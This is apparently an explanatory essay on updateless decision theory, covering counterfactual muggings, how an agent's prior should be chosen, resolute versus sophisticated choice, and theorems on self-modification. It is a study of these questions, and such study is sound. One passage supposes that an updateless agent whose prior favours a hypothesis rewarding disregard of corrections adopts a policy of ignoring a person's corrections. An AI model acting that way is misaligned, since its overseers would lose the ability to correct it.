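The two agents act differently only if the god also cares about what the agent would have done without a comet, which gives the case the same structure as Lizard World. A far-fetched hypothesis can therefore control an updateful agent's choices only while the evidence leaves it some probability. It can keep controlling an updateless agent's choices after the evidence has refuted it, provided that it makes payoffs depend on what the agent does in other branches. Demski's reply holds for hypotheses of this kind but doesn't extend to refuted heavens in general.

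**Simplicity.** A penalty for long descriptions applies before any evidence arrives, so it affects both agents. Demski mentions the Solomonoff distribution, a prior over computable worlds that roughly halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra binary digit in the shortest program that produces it. If the clause about lizards takes 20 extra digits, its probability falls by a factor of about a million, and the reward needed to stop the agent paying Omega rises to more than $5 billion. But a few more digits can describe a far larger reward. If utility has no upper limit, both this reward and the one the god offers for avoiding apples can grow much faster than the penalty.

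Demski qualifies his claim about simplicity. A hypothesis about lizards who watch Earth has to specify Earth, which makes it longer and therefore less probable. He points out that the lizards might reward behaviour in many worlds, in which case the hypothesis needn't specify Earth. If utility has an upper limit, though, spreading the reward over many worlds leaves less reward for what the agent does on Earth. He says this is arguably as reassuring as a lower prior probability. He also raises the possibility that the lizards reward only agents who refuse muggings in every other world.

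Whether this possibility changes what the agent does on Earth depends on how the lizards reward refusal. Suppose the best outcome scores 100 points and the worst 0, and being willing to pay Omega gains an average of half a point in each world where Omega makes the offer. The prior gives 1 per cent to Lizard World, 50 per cent to Earth and 49 per cent to 99 other worlds with their own Omegas. If the lizards divide their 100 points equally among refusals on Earth and the 99 other worlds, refusing on Earth earns one point, which is worth 0.01 points in expectation. Paying on Earth is worth 0.25, so the agent pays there. Suppose instead that the lizards give all 100 points to an agent that refuses everywhere and nothing to any other. Refusing everywhere is then worth 1 point in expectation and paying everywhere is worth 0.495, so the agent refuses everywhere, including on Earth.

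An upper limit on utility still helps, because it prevents a tiny probability from being multiplied by an enormous reward. With a limit of 100 points, a world with a probability of one in a million can contribute at most 0.0001 points in expectation, so it can change only choices where less than that is at stake. The limit gives less protection against a strange world with a probability as high as 1 per cent, which can contribute up to 1 point.

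**Correction by a person.** An updateless agent treats a person's correction as one more observation. In an ordinary problem, its policy can include accepting the correction. But a hypothesis that rewards disregarding corrections can have enough weight in the prior that the agent chooses a policy of disregarding them, and the correction can't lower that weight. A correction made before the agent fixes its prior can lower the weight, because the agent will then build the correction into the prior.

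### Caring about worlds that are not real

Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) reaches a similar result with hypotheses that are harder to dismiss and involve no lizards or rewards. In its example, the designers of a superintelligent machine don't know whether people value rainbows or puppies, and give each a 50% chance. The machine will be able to tell which within three seconds of being switched on. If people value rainbows, filling the universe with them is worth 100. If people value puppies, filling it with puppies is worth 90, because puppies are harder to make.

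In the simple version, each hypothesis assigns value only to what the machine makes in the world where that hypothesis is true. Demski then supposes that each hypothesis also assigns equal value to what the machine would have made in the other world. He calls these hypotheses "nosy neighbors", a phrase he credits to a researcher known as Diffractor.

| Policy | Each hypothesis counts only its own world | Each hypothesis counts both worlds equally |
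|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Find out and make what people value | 95 | 95 |
| Find out and make the other thing | 0 | 95 |

In the simple version, the updateless machine learns what people value and acts on it, while in the other version it makes rainbows whatever it learns. If people value rainbows, then under the hypothesis the policy of always making them is worth 100 in the real world and 100 in the counterfactual world, for an average of 100.

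The result depends on how much value each hypothesis gives to what happens in the other world. If that is a fraction s of full value, always making rainbows is worth 50(1 + s), while finding out is still worth 95. The machine therefore disregards what it learns only if s is above 0.9. If puppies were worth 10 instead of 90, finding out would be worth 55, and the machine would disregard what it learns whenever s was above 0.1. A machine is more likely to ignore the evidence when one set of values is much easier to satisfy than the other.

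Demski objects to giving these hypotheses a probability of zero, because human values may really extend beyond the physical world. Someone who cares about what happens in the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation on a grid with fixed rules, cares about something besides the physical world. Mathematics includes exact descriptions of other possible worlds, or good approximations of them, so a person who cares about mathematical facts may care indirectly about what happens in those worlds. Beliefs alone can have the same effect, for example if someone believes that Omega simulates the rainbow world and creates or destroys real puppies depending on what happens there.

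A commenter on the essay thought that the updateless machine was right. If both hypotheses give equal weight to either world, the machine has no reason to find out which world it is in, and it should make rainbows because they take fewer resources. Demski agreed, provided that the even split really describes what people want. But if people have definite values and are merely unsure what they are, always making rainbows would be a catastrophe for people who turn out to value puppies, and the machine could have avoided it. He wanted a machine that does well by people's true values, even if another policy scores higher on their present estimate of those values. The commenter was not sure that this distinction holds if both hypotheses give equal weight to either world.

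## Which prior to fix, and at what moment

An updateless agent pays the counterfactual mugger if its fixed prior gives heads a probability above 100/10,100, or about 1 per cent. An agent that fixed its prior before the toss gives heads a probability of one half, so it pays. An agent that fixed its prior just after seeing tails gives heads a probability of zero, so it refuses, as an updateful agent would. Both agents choose the best policy under a fixed prior and keep to it, so the updateless rule alone doesn't determine whether an agent pays.

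The agent could also fix its prior at a moment in between. Suppose that before it sees the coin, two independent witnesses, each right 95 per cent of the time, tell it that the coin landed tails.

| When the agent fixes its prior | Probability of heads | Expected value of paying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | 50% | +$4,950 | Pay |
| After one witness reports tails | 5% | +$405 | Pay |
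| After both witnesses report tails | 0.28% | −$72 | Refuse |
| After seeing the coin | 0% | −$100 | Refuse |

All four agents know that the coin landed tails when Omega asks for the money, but only two pay. The 1 per cent threshold depends on the stakes. If Omega asks for c dollars and offers a prize of B dollars, the threshold is c/(c + B), so a prize of $10 million lowers it to about one in 100,000. The agent that heard both witnesses would then pay too, but the agent that started from zero would refuse whatever the prize.

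In the usual telling, Omega announces that the coin has landed tails, but people who analyse the problem still give the agent an even prior over heads and tails. Demski's 2024 essay draws attention to this step. In Newcomb's problem the probabilities in the story can serve as the prior, but in the mugging somebody has to construct a prior from the story, which Demski thinks is extremely important work. In a thought experiment we can avoid the ambiguity by stating the prior, but a real agent has to get its prior from somewhere, and writers on the subject have suggested several sources.

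### A very broad prior

One candidate is a prior as broad as Solomonoff's. It doesn't depend on who the agent is or when it was born, and it gives some weight to every computable world. It also handles the mugging well when nothing else interferes. Let h be the total weight of the worlds where Omega plays its game and the coin lands heads, and t the total for tails. The agent pays if 10,000h > 100t, so h only has to be more than a hundredth of t. A prior that treats the two sides of a coin alike meets this condition, even if both weights are tiny.

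That calculation leaves out Lizard World and every other world where payoffs depend on how the agent answers Omega. In a dialogue in Demski's essay, even an imaginary defender of UDT rejects a very broad prior because of such worlds.

A very early prior may also leave the agent unsure what it values. One LessWrong contributor asked how an agent can know what it cares about if it has gone back so far that it doesn't know who or where it is. A woman who cares about her sister, for example, may not be able to identify her sister from a prior that contains none of her memories. UDT has usually avoided this problem by assuming the agent has a fixed utility function from the beginning. The contributor tentatively suggested also going back to earlier preferences, including preferences about how one's values should change. The earlier self might then instruct the agent to change what it values, which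 the contributor admitted was odd.

Another reader proposed a compromise in which the agent chooses its policy from a state of only modestly less knowledge, and only for the medium term. Choosing with less knowledge can let the agent coordinate its acts across more possibilities, but it makes the policy less likely to be relevant to the agent's actual situation. The reader didn't say how far back the agent should go.

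### One's own present beliefs

Demski's imaginary defender wants to use exactly our own prior. The defender also warns that an agent whose prior contains too much knowledge would reject trades between branches that we would endorse.

"Present beliefs" must mean the beliefs the agent holds at one chosen moment. If the agent replaced its prior with its latest beliefs before every act, it would be updateful. If it fixes today's beliefs as its prior, it will pay Omega for coins that land tails tomorrow but refuse to pay for a coin that it saw land tails yesterday. It therefore needs a reason to prefer today's beliefs to yesterday's.

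The defender says an agent has no choice but to trust its own beliefs, because they are the most accurate description of reality it can give. The defender supports this with work by the philosopher Ben Levinstein. Suppose an agent rates each possible set of beliefs by how well its later decisions would turn out if it acted on them. If it uses its own beliefs to calculate these ratings, those beliefs tend to get the best rating.

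Demski replies that this works only for alternatives the agent can write down in full. Alice can think that Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers, because he has seen more, without knowing what his beliefs are. She then treats his probabilities by what philosophers call the reflection principle:

P_A(X | P_B(X) = y) = y.

Suppose Alice trusts Bob's beliefs, so that if she learns he gives X a probability of y, she gives it the same probability. She can trust her own future beliefs in the same way. A defender of updatelessness answers that Alice can treat Bob's opinion as one more observation, so she needn't change her prior. Demski replies that to plan for every set of beliefs Bob might have, Alice must fit all of them inside her own, which may be impossible if his beliefs are as extensive as hers. But Demski worries that this reply makes updatelessness look like a perfect ideal that limited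 agents approximate, which he doesn't want to concede.

### A reconstructed starting point

Some agents never chose a moment at which to fix a prior. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham, 2010) proposes that an agent should reconstruct the policy it would have wanted at the start. Meacham was responding to Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, who described cases where an agent reasoning one step at a time knowingly makes choices that lead to disaster.

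In one case, Satan offers Eve infinitely many pieces of an apple, each half the size of the one before. Eating the whole apple is worth 1, but if she accepts infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10. Taking each piece makes her slightly better off whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up at −9. If she could bind herself in advance, she would accept only finitely many. Arntzenius and his colleagues blamed her inability to bind herself, not standard decision theory. Meacham objected that an Eve who can bind herself faces a different problem, so her success there doesn't justify a rule that leads to −9 for an Eve who can't.

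His alternative tells an agent to do what it would have wanted to bind itself to do. Let S be a strategy that assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face. The strategy's "cohesive expected utility" is

Σ_w ic(w : S) · iu(w),

where ic stands for the agent's initial credences (its starting probabilities), iu for its initial utilities, and ic(w : S) for the initial probability of world w if the agent follows S. Causal and evidential decision theorists can each supply their own reading of "if". The agent finds the strategy with the highest total and performs the act which that strategy prescribes. It doesn't need willpower or an earlier promise. The formula has nearly the same form as the updateless one, with ic in place of P.

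In a second version, Meacham replaces the initial utilities with the agent's current ones and allows for uncertainty about where the agent started:

Σ_i cr(ic_i) Σ_w ic_i(w : S) · u(w).

Here cr(ic_i) is the agent's current probability that its initial credences were ic_i. Suppose someone in the mugging is 80 per cent sure that she initially gave heads a probability of one half, and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that she gave it 0.1 per cent. Her weighted average for heads is about 40 per cent, so she pays. The second version can therefore guide an agent that doesn't remember its initial credences but has some opinion about what they were.

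Meacham considers three meanings of "initial". The first is the earliest credences the agent ever had, which would tie the policy to what an infant happened to believe. This choice seems arbitrary to him, since one could as easily pick the last credences. The second, which he prefers, is the credences the agent ought to have with no evidence at all, which he calls "ur-priors". Philosophers disagree about whether all agents ought to have the same ur-priors. This kind of prior has to cover everything, so Lizard World can influence the agent again. The third meaning, which Dennis Whitcomb suggested to him, is the initial credences of an ideal subject in the agent's situation.

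Meacham also answers people who ask why an agent should use its initial credences instead of its better-informed current ones. If the objector thinks the reasonable act is the one that maximises expected utility under current credences, he says, the objector is assuming the theory in dispute. If the reasonable act is the one the cohesive rule prescribes, then an agent who follows the rule is already being reasonable. He thinks the rule has to be justified by giving intuitively correct answers. This helps less in the counterfactual mugging, where people's intuitions conflict. Meacham himself also finds some of the rule's consequences counterintuitive. For example, under the rule an alcoholic should go to a bar because the best strategy is to go and not drink, even though she expects to drink once she is there.

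Meacham also discusses an agent whose initial credences already contain the evidence. In the transparent-box problem, suppose she starts out certain that the box that might have held the million is empty. She never expects to get the million by leaving the $1,000, so she takes the $1,000 even if she can bind herself in advance. One might object that agents like her do badly on average, given the true chances of a correct prediction. Meacham answers that if she doesn't know the chances, the objection relies merely on her ignorance. If she does know them, her initial credences violate something like the Principal Principle, which requires an agent's credences to match the chances it knows.

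This principle gives an agent in the mugging a reason to start with a probability of one half for tails if its prior includes the fact that the coin is fair but not the fact that it landed tails. It gives no reason for the prior to include only the first fact, and it is of little help with Nesov's coin, which was practically certain to land tails all along.

### When commitment first became possible

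An updateful agent that heard about the mugging before the toss would sign Nesov's contract. If it could sign a general contract covering all such future games, it would want to sign as early as possible, while it still gave both sides of each coin a fair chance. This suggests fixing the prior as the beliefs the agent held when it could first commit itself. The agent would have chosen its policy under those beliefs, so we don't need to imagine an ideal subject or a mind without evidence. The proposal depends partly on whether an agent would want to bind itself this way, which is a question about self-modification.

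The date on which an agent fixes its prior can be an accident, however. Suppose two agents both see a coin land tails on Tuesday, and Omega asks each for $100 on Thursday. One became able to make commitments on Monday and the other on Wednesday. The first pays and the second refuses, although they have seen the same things and now have the same beliefs about the coin.

In one of Meacham's variations on Newcomb's problem, the predictor makes its prediction before the agent is born. An agent that reasons causally can't influence the prediction by binding itself, so it will still take both boxes and get only $1,000. An agent that reasons evidentially will bind itself to leave the $1,000, because it expects agents who do so to find the million. The two can have the same beliefs at the same moment and still commit to different policies.

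If the agent should act on the commitment it would have wanted to make earlier, whether or not it could have made one, then its ability to commit doesn't matter. We would then need some other reason to fix its prior at the moment it could first commit, rather than use its initial credences.

### A prior still to be worked out

Demski thinks that we don't yet know which prior we should use, and that we should keep revising our answer as we learn more. To argue for this, he supposes that we know exactly what people value and can build a machine that follows UDT, so we only have to choose its prior. The defender wants to give the machine the human prior, but nobody knows precisely what that is, so the defender suggests that the machine study people to estimate it.

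Suppose we have narrowed the human prior to two possibilities, P1 and P2. We can't tell which one better represents our beliefs, but the machine will be able to. P1 is in fact ours, and P2 is so bad that a machine following UDT with a 50–50 mixture of the two would cause a catastrophe, judged by P1. The defender agrees that the machine should be updateful about which prior is ours. Demski replies that we are in the same position as the machine. We are unsure of our own prior, so "use your own prior" doesn't tell us what to do, and we too should revise the prior as we learn more about which one is right.

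The LessWrong user cousin_it objected that ordinary UDT can already handle this. Suppose one envelope contains $100, another leads to a loss of $10,000, and a long computation would reveal which is which. An updateless machine can deal with this without changing its prior. If it has time to run the computation, its policy is to run it and open the right envelope. If it doesn't, it opens neither, because picking at random has an expected value of −$4,950.

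The objection can be put in terms of P1 and P2. Write E₁ and E₂ for expected utility under the two priors, and π for the machine's policy. It maximises

½E₁[u | π] + ½E₂[u | π].

Suppose the first term depends only on what the machine does after finding that P1 is the human prior, and the second only on what it does after finding that P2 is. The machine can then choose the best response to each discovery separately, just as the doctor chose a treatment for each test result. Learning which prior is the human one does no harm, and the catastrophe in Demski's example doesn't happen.

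Demski accepted this for hypotheses that "play nice", but replied that some hypotheses assign value to what happens in worlds where they are false, as in his example about rainbows and puppies. The same can happen when the machine is uncertain about a prior. For the envelopes, such a hypothesis would be that the left envelope contains the $100 even in the world where the right one does.

Suppose each hypothesis includes this claim about its own envelope, and both worlds count in full. Under either hypothesis, opening whichever envelope the computation picks out brings one gain of $100 and one loss of $10,000, for a total of −$9,900. Always opening the left envelope is worth $200 under one hypothesis and −$20,000 under the other, which also averages −$9,900. Opening neither is worth $0, so the machine leaves both envelopes shut, even after it has finished the computation and knows where the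 $100 is.

Cousin_it couldn't see how a hypothesis like that made sense. Demski defended such hypotheses as mathematically possible, but said his argument didn't require them to make sense. A broad prior contains a lot of nonsense, and he thinks it is hard to rule out without learning. He added that someone who thought such hypotheses always made sense might have no complaint against UDT, since its sacrifices for them would be ordinary counterfactual muggings.

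The objection succeeds against the example as first stated. Uncertainty between two priors doesn't by itself require an agent to abandon a fixed policy, because the policy can include what to do once the agent learns the answer. Demski's case needs at least one hypothesis whose value depends on what the agent does in worlds where that hypothesis is false. He later credited a discussion with cousin_it as a particular inspiration for *Geometric UDT*, which contains the concrete proposal his 2024 essay lacked.

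### Whether there is a correct prior to find

Demski came to describe the goal as finding "the correct" prior, because uncertainty about which beliefs we should endorse seemed to him more important than uncertainty about what we believe. Strict subjectivists about probability say that no coin is really fair, and that 50–50 odds describe our ignorance of how it will land. Yet when we put an updateless agent in the mugging, we assume that one half is the right probability for it to use. Demski infers that we need a standard for priors beyond accuracy, since the most accurate probability of heads for a coin that landed tails is zero. He would call a coin fair if it belongs naturally to a sequence of tosses in which the frequency of heads approaches one half and there is no other pattern he could exploit.

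One reader agreed that priors might not be merely subjective, but thought that working out what they should be was a task for philosophy and had little to do with learning. A second wondered why an agent should expect this kind of revision to be safe, since someone could punish it for updating on its beliefs about which prior to endorse as easily as for updating on anything else. This reader also thought the choice of prior would always be partly arbitrary, because we have to extrapolate from whatever we happen to have observed. Demski said he was comfortable assuming that nobody would punish such updates, as long as the resulting theory also behaved fairly sensibly when somebody did. This assumption limits the problems his approach is meant to solve, and the second reader's worry still applies to other problems.

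In *Geometric UDT*, Demski suggests that uncertainty about one's values can be restated as uncertainty about the correct prior. A commenter asked whether the correct prior would then depend on one's values. If so, two agents with the same evidence could both reason correctly and still fix different priors because their values differ. Macé, Clifton and a co-author, whose earlier proposal Demski built on, allow an agent to revise its prior when it becomes aware of new possibilities.

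### What the agent has to bring to the problem

Demski returned to the choice of prior in a 2026 essay about what it means to put an agent into a decision problem. He defines a decision procedure as a function that takes an agent's current beliefs and available acts and returns an act. A decision problem takes a whole procedure and returns a world, possibly with some randomness. It may run the procedure more than once, for example when Omega runs it on an imagined situation to find out what the agent would do there.

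He calls a problem calibrated for a procedure if the probabilities the procedure is given after each observation match the true probabilities when that procedure is in use. He thinks it is unfair to misdescribe a situation to an agent and then blame it for choosing badly. The transparent-box problem passes this test, but a well-known puzzle about smoking fails it for causal decision theory. In that puzzle, a gene causes both smoking and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless, so a causal decision theorist smokes whether or not she has the gene. If she knows this about herself, the statistics linking smoking to the gene can't apply to her.

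If we judge procedures by their average result, the updateless policy is the best one for any calibrated problem. But no single updateless procedure is best for all of them. Suppose Omega asks two agents for $100 after their coins land tails. One agent's coin was fair, while the other's had a 0.5 per cent chance of landing heads. Both agents are now certain of tails, so if their current beliefs about the coin consist only of the probabilities of heads and tails, those beliefs are identical. Before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of $4,950 for the first agent and −$49.50 for the second. A procedure that uses only the agents' current beliefs can't pay in one case and refuse in the other.

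The updateless procedure therefore has to include the right prior. Demski considers this a real disadvantage compared with causal and evidential decision theory, which need only the agent's current beliefs and options (and, for causal decision theory, information about what causes what). Those two theories, however, are optimal in fewer problems. An agent could remember how its coin was made and use that to work out the missing prior, but then it would be doing something close to Meacham's second version.

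He thinks the drawback is small for agents that come with a prior, such as AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses a form of Solomonoff's prior. It is large if the agent's concepts change over time. One possible solution is to make the prior part of the agent's current state, alongside its posterior.

The philosopher Will MacAskill had earlier criticised judging a choice by the prior for the problem. Suppose someone expects to like avocado sandwiches more than hummus, then tastes both and prefers hummus. Judged only by the prior, avocado is still the better choice. An updateless agent avoids this mistake if its plan includes the tasting, because "taste both, then choose" is a better plan than "always choose avocado". The objection would succeed if the plan left out the tasting, so the result again depends on where the problem begins.

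Demski acknowledges that calibration is a strong assumption. Agents can be badly mistaken about their circumstances, and updating by Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee that they will become calibrated. He also describes a stricter form of calibration that favours updateful agents, in which Omega may only imagine agents who know they might be imaginary. Suppose Omega makes its prediction on heads by simulating the agent being asked for $100. If the agent thinks it equally likely that it is the real agent on tails or the simulated one on heads, paying has an expected value of $4,950 under its current beliefs, so it pays without consulting an earlier prior. Demski prefers the looser form because it seems to cover more problems, though he says he could come to see the two as equally general.

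### Which mathematics the prior contains

Even if we settled on a date for the prior, we would still have to decide how much mathematics it should contain. Demski calls this one of the main philosophical questions for people who accept UDT. In the version of the mugging that uses a binary digit of π, the agent can get from the prior to the posterior by calculation alone, without any new observation.

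Standard probability theory gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1, including the value of the digit of π. An agent whose prior follows this rule therefore refuses to pay whenever the digit is unfavorable. Solomonoff's prior behaves in much the same way, because every correct program for π prints the right digit. The agent refuses even if nobody could have calculated the digit, which is the case where Demski thought it reasonable to pay.

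A more ignorant prior can give the false digit a positive probability, and whether the agent pays then depends on how much calculation it has done. If it has run a quick program that is right 98 per cent of the time, it gives the other digit a 2 per cent chance, so paying has an expected value of $102 and it pays. If it first runs a better program that is right 99.5 per cent of the time, the expected value is −$49.50 and it refuses. The agent can run both programs in the same afternoon without getting any new evidence about the outside world.

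An ignorant prior also has to describe what would happen if the false statement were true. The contributor who asked how an ignorant agent could know its values compared the millionth digit of π with the statement that there are infinitely many primes. A belief about the digit could change without disturbing much else, but it is hard to imagine a competent mathematician who believes there are finitely many primes, because that belief would conflict with so much of what she knows. Before paying, an agent would want to know how Omega decided what would have happened in the impossible case, and whether the method was fair.

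The same difficulty arises in reconstructing a prior. To recover the beliefs it would have had without any evidence, an agent has to remove what it learned by observation while keeping some or all of what it learned by reasoning. A LessWrong commenter doubted that the two can be separated cleanly. A defender of revisable priors replied by agreeing that we don't know how to assign prior probabilities to mathematical statements, but said that this is a problem for every decision theory that relies on them.

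## Whether an agent would choose to stop updating

Under Meacham's rule, an agent acts the way it would earlier have wanted to commit itself to act. Defenders of updatelessness also make a bolder claim, that an updateful agent able to rewrite its own code would actually commit itself, because it can foresee what it will do if it keeps updating. They conclude that we might as well start with an agent that doesn't update.

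### The argument in the mugging

Suppose an updateful agent hears on Monday that Omega will play the counterfactual mugging with it on Tuesday. Its reasoning goes like this:

1. If the coin lands tails, the agent will be certain of tails and will refuse to pay, because paying would only cost it $100.
2. Omega can predict the refusal, so the agent would get nothing on heads either. Leaving its code alone is worth $0.
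3. If it changes its code so that it pays on tails, Omega will predict that instead. By Monday's beliefs, the change is worth $4,950.
4. It should therefore change its code, as long as doing so costs less than $4,950.

The agent follows its ordinary updateful rule throughout. On Monday it still gives heads a probability of one half, and rewriting itself has the highest expected value. The argument assumes that the agent hears about the game in time, that the rewrite will work, and that Omega's prediction will depend on the new code.

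Monday's agent dislikes refusing on tails, so it rewrites its code to prevent the refusal. This does not save it from regret, because an agent that refuses on tails keeps its $100 and regrets nothing.

The agent can't foresee every game it will face, so it would do better to adopt a general rule. If K is everything it knows on Monday, its new code will follow whichever policy π maximises

Σ_w P(w | K) · u(w, π).

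The rewritten agent is updateless about whatever it learns after Monday, but it still uses everything it learned before. *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, accepts that powerful agents would rewrite themselves to act much as UDT recommends, "but only for future decisions". It finds no strong reason for them to ignore what they already know. In the essay's version of the game, Omega offers the agent $10 on tails and pays it $1,000 on heads if it would have turned the $10 down. Before the toss, a policy of turning down the $10 is worth an expected $500, compared with $5 for taking it. But if the agent sees tails before it hears about the game, taking the $10 seems best.

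So the argument does not support using a prior from before all evidence. It covers Nesov's original story, in which the agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed, only if the agent had already adopted a general rule.

The rewritten agent can still act on much of what it learns after Monday. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) shows this with a mugging in which the coin has an unknown bias, every bias is equally likely, and the agent watches some demonstration tosses first. Omega asks for $10 on tails and pays $100 on heads (the sides of the coin are matched to Nesov's). Suppose all ten demonstration tosses land tails, so that the next toss has an 11 in 12 chance of landing tails. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after seeing those ten tosses, paying has an expected value of 100 × 1/12 − 10 × 11/12, or about −$0.83, and the agent refuses. If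 the demonstration had been eight tosses, all tails, the agent would have paid.

Omega could instead pay out on heads with probability equal to the agent's total probability of paying across every demonstration it might have seen. Being willing to pay after ten tails then raises the agent's chance of a payout on heads whatever the demonstration showed, so the agent pays. The agent acts on the demonstration exactly when Omega also takes it into account.

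### Sophisticated and resolute choice

Philosophers studied this kind of conflict between earlier and later choices well before UDT. They distinguish three ways of handling a plan that one will later want to drop. A naive chooser picks the plan that looks best now and assumes it will follow through. A sophisticated chooser works out what it will do at each later point, reasoning backwards from the last choice, and picks the best plan among those it will carry out. A resolute chooser picks the best plan overall and sticks to it. Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in a 1990 book.

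Suppose that before the toss a lawyer offers to draw up Nesov's contract, under which the agent loses $1,000 if it refuses to pay. The lawyer's fee is $500.

| Chooser | Buys the contract? | On tails | Average result | Average result if there is no contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | No | Refuses | $0 | $0 |
| Sophisticated | Yes | Pays | $4,450 | $0 |
| Resolute | No | Pays | $4,950 | $4,950 |

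The naive chooser expects to pay anyway, so it thinks the contract is a waste of $500. The sophisticated chooser knows that it would refuse without the contract. If no lawyer is available, it plans to refuse and then refuses.

The sophisticated chooser is therefore dynamically consistent in one ordinary sense, because it always does what it planned. It would like to plan on paying, but it knows it wouldn't follow that plan, so it doesn't adopt it. Whether it also "carries out the plan it judged best" depends on whether we compare all plans or only the ones it would follow. An updateful agent is a naive chooser if it hears of the game before the toss, plans to pay, and then changes its mind.

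Schwarz calls a plan rationally choosable if it would be rational to pick it when the options are whole plans, and rationally implementable if each step would be rational when the time came. For an updateful agent, paying on tails is choosable but not implementable. Schwarz discusses whether choosable plans must be implementable in simple cases where the agent learns nothing relevant between one choice and the next. In the mugging, however, the agent learns how the coin landed. A defender of sophisticated choice can therefore accept that choosable plans must be implementable in the simple cases and still think it reasonable to refuse Omega.

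### Whether a theory has to recommend itself

This distinction came up in the comments on Soto's 2024 essay. Soto had described causal and evidential decision theory as dynamically unstable because an agent following either would want to commit to paying, but wouldn't pay if it hadn't committed. Sylvester Kollin objected that a sophisticated chooser would refuse to pay and still be dynamically consistent.

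Wei Dai replied that Soto seemed to have a different property in mind, which Dai called "self-endorsement". A decision theory has this property if an agent using it would keep it even when able to rewrite itself to use any other. Dai thought that sophisticated choice seemed to lack self-endorsement, because before hearing how the coin had landed, a sophisticated chooser would turn itself into an agent that pays. Kollin linked this to what philosophers call self-recommendation. In Richard Pettigrew's definition, a decision theory recommends itself if it is a permissible choice of decision theory by its own standards. Kollin agreed that sophisticated choice might undermine itself, but he didn't think this was immediately clear. It might depend on what resolute choice is, since McClennen sometimes seems to mean an ability to make mental commitments and sometimes a particular sensitivity to the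 circumstances of a choice.

Soto calls a theory stable if an agent following it always acts as a resolute agent with the same theory would. Kollin rightly objected that this was a bit question-begging. On Soto's definition, any departure from resolute choice counts as instability, so we can't use instability to argue that resolute choice is better.

Dai's test avoids this problem because the agent uses its own theory to decide whether to replace it. But a theory can fail the test for reasons unrelated to its quality. Suppose Omega pays $1 million to any agent whose code picks acts in alphabetical order, whatever those acts are. Causal, evidential and updateless agents would all want to become alphabetical choosers if they would lose little enough by choosing that way later. Self-recommendation is a reasonable requirement only if we exclude worlds where agents are rewarded for how they think.

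### Intending and binding

In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni accepts that an agent may have good reason to bind itself on Monday, but denies that this gives it a reason to pay on Tuesday if it didn't bind itself. He relies on Brian Hedden's idea of time-slice rationality, under which what is rational for a person at a given moment depends on their perspective at that moment. Monday's self and Tuesday's self mostly share the same values but have different evidence. To Tuesday's self, Monday's self is like another person it may need to coordinate with.

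DiGiovanni thinks an agent should bind its later self to pay if it can, in which case we don't need a special updateless theory to explain the payment. But intending to pay doesn't bind the later self, which has no more duty to honour the intention than other people have to follow a social norm because someone has endorsed it.

One objection is that every decision involves some delay between intending and acting, so rationality must require people to follow through on their intentions. DiGiovanni replies that usually nothing relevant changes in between. When something does change, people often have other reasons to follow through. For example, someone who has promised to keep a friend's secret will feel guilty about telling it, even if she becomes confident she would get away with it. But DiGiovanni finds it hard to imagine deciding to leave the $1,000 in the transparent-box problem and then,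 with both boxes open in front of him, feeling worse about taking it.

DiGiovanni also answers a puzzle from Joe Carlsmith about Parfit's hitchhiker, a man who will die in the desert unless a driver rescues him. The driver will do so only if he predicts that the man will pay him in the city. Carlsmith observes that the man would gladly rig a bomb to blow off his own arm if he failed to pay, and asks why he shouldn't skip the bomb and just pay. DiGiovanni asks us to imagine that the man's mother, who values his survival as much as he does, meets them in the city. The driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that she burn $5. Agreeing seems pointless, since her son is already safe.

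The comparison leaves out that the driver predicted what the man would do, not what his mother would do. If the rescue had depended on a prediction about her, an updateless mother would burn the money. Her case therefore supports the claim that payment is pointless only if one already assumes that the prediction stops mattering after the rescue.

DiGiovanni's other objection, that sometimes there was no earlier self who could have wanted to bind the later one, is harder to answer. He grants that people might reasonably convince themselves in advance to be updateless, but he notes that nobody was around to do this before knowing whether they would exist. He also worries that people who mistake an intention for a commitment will make the sacrifice without getting the benefit, because they could have decided otherwise. The rewriting argument supports commitments that an agent could have made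 at some point in its life, but updateless agents also honour commitments that nobody was ever in a position to make, and those need a separate justification.

### When an updateless agent would leave itself alone

An updateless agent seems to have no reason to rewrite itself, since it already does what it would have committed itself to do. When Demski published *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* in 2024, he knew of no theorem showing this. In 2025, he and his two co-authors offered several such theorems, which they describe as mathematical sketches.

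Demski and colleagues say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them over time. Some acts in their model are self-modifications, which change what the agent will do after some other observation. Each of these has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but does not modify the agent. For example, a robot that rewires itself with a soldering iron could instead pretend to use the iron. For any policy π that includes self-modification, they can then define an effective policy, eff(π), which produces the same outward behaviour without any self-modification.

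Their first theorem is about UDT1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once. It assumes what they call policy fairness, meaning that a policy's expected utility depends only on its effective behaviour:

E[u | π] = E[u | eff(π)].

The proof is that for any policy that includes self-modification, some policy without it is worth just as much, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. In the mugging, "rewrite yourself to pay, then pay" and "pretend to rewrite yourself, then pay" are both worth $4,950. An agent might still rewrite itself when the two options are worth the same.

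The result concerns what the agent concludes using its own prior. If policy fairness holds, an updateless agent that refuses Omega for the sake of Lizard World also won't want to rewrite itself. Its stability is therefore no evidence that its prior is good.

Demski and colleagues find the theorem unsatisfying for a different reason. Any realistic agent would have to trust a later self whose choices it can't predict, but an agent that settles everything in one calculation never has to. They therefore turn to the original theory, now called UDT1.0, which still uses the prior but chooses only the act for the current observation.

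UDT1.0 has trouble coordinating with itself. In one example, an agent has to choose twice between pressing a red button and a green one, and someone erases its memory of the first press and tells it it is now choosing for the second time. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. Let g be the probability that it presses green on the other occasion, and suppose its present choice doesn't affect g. Pressing green is then worth 10g dollars in expectation and pressing red 5(1 − g), so it presses red if g is below one third. Such an agent would gain by rewriting itself to press green every time.

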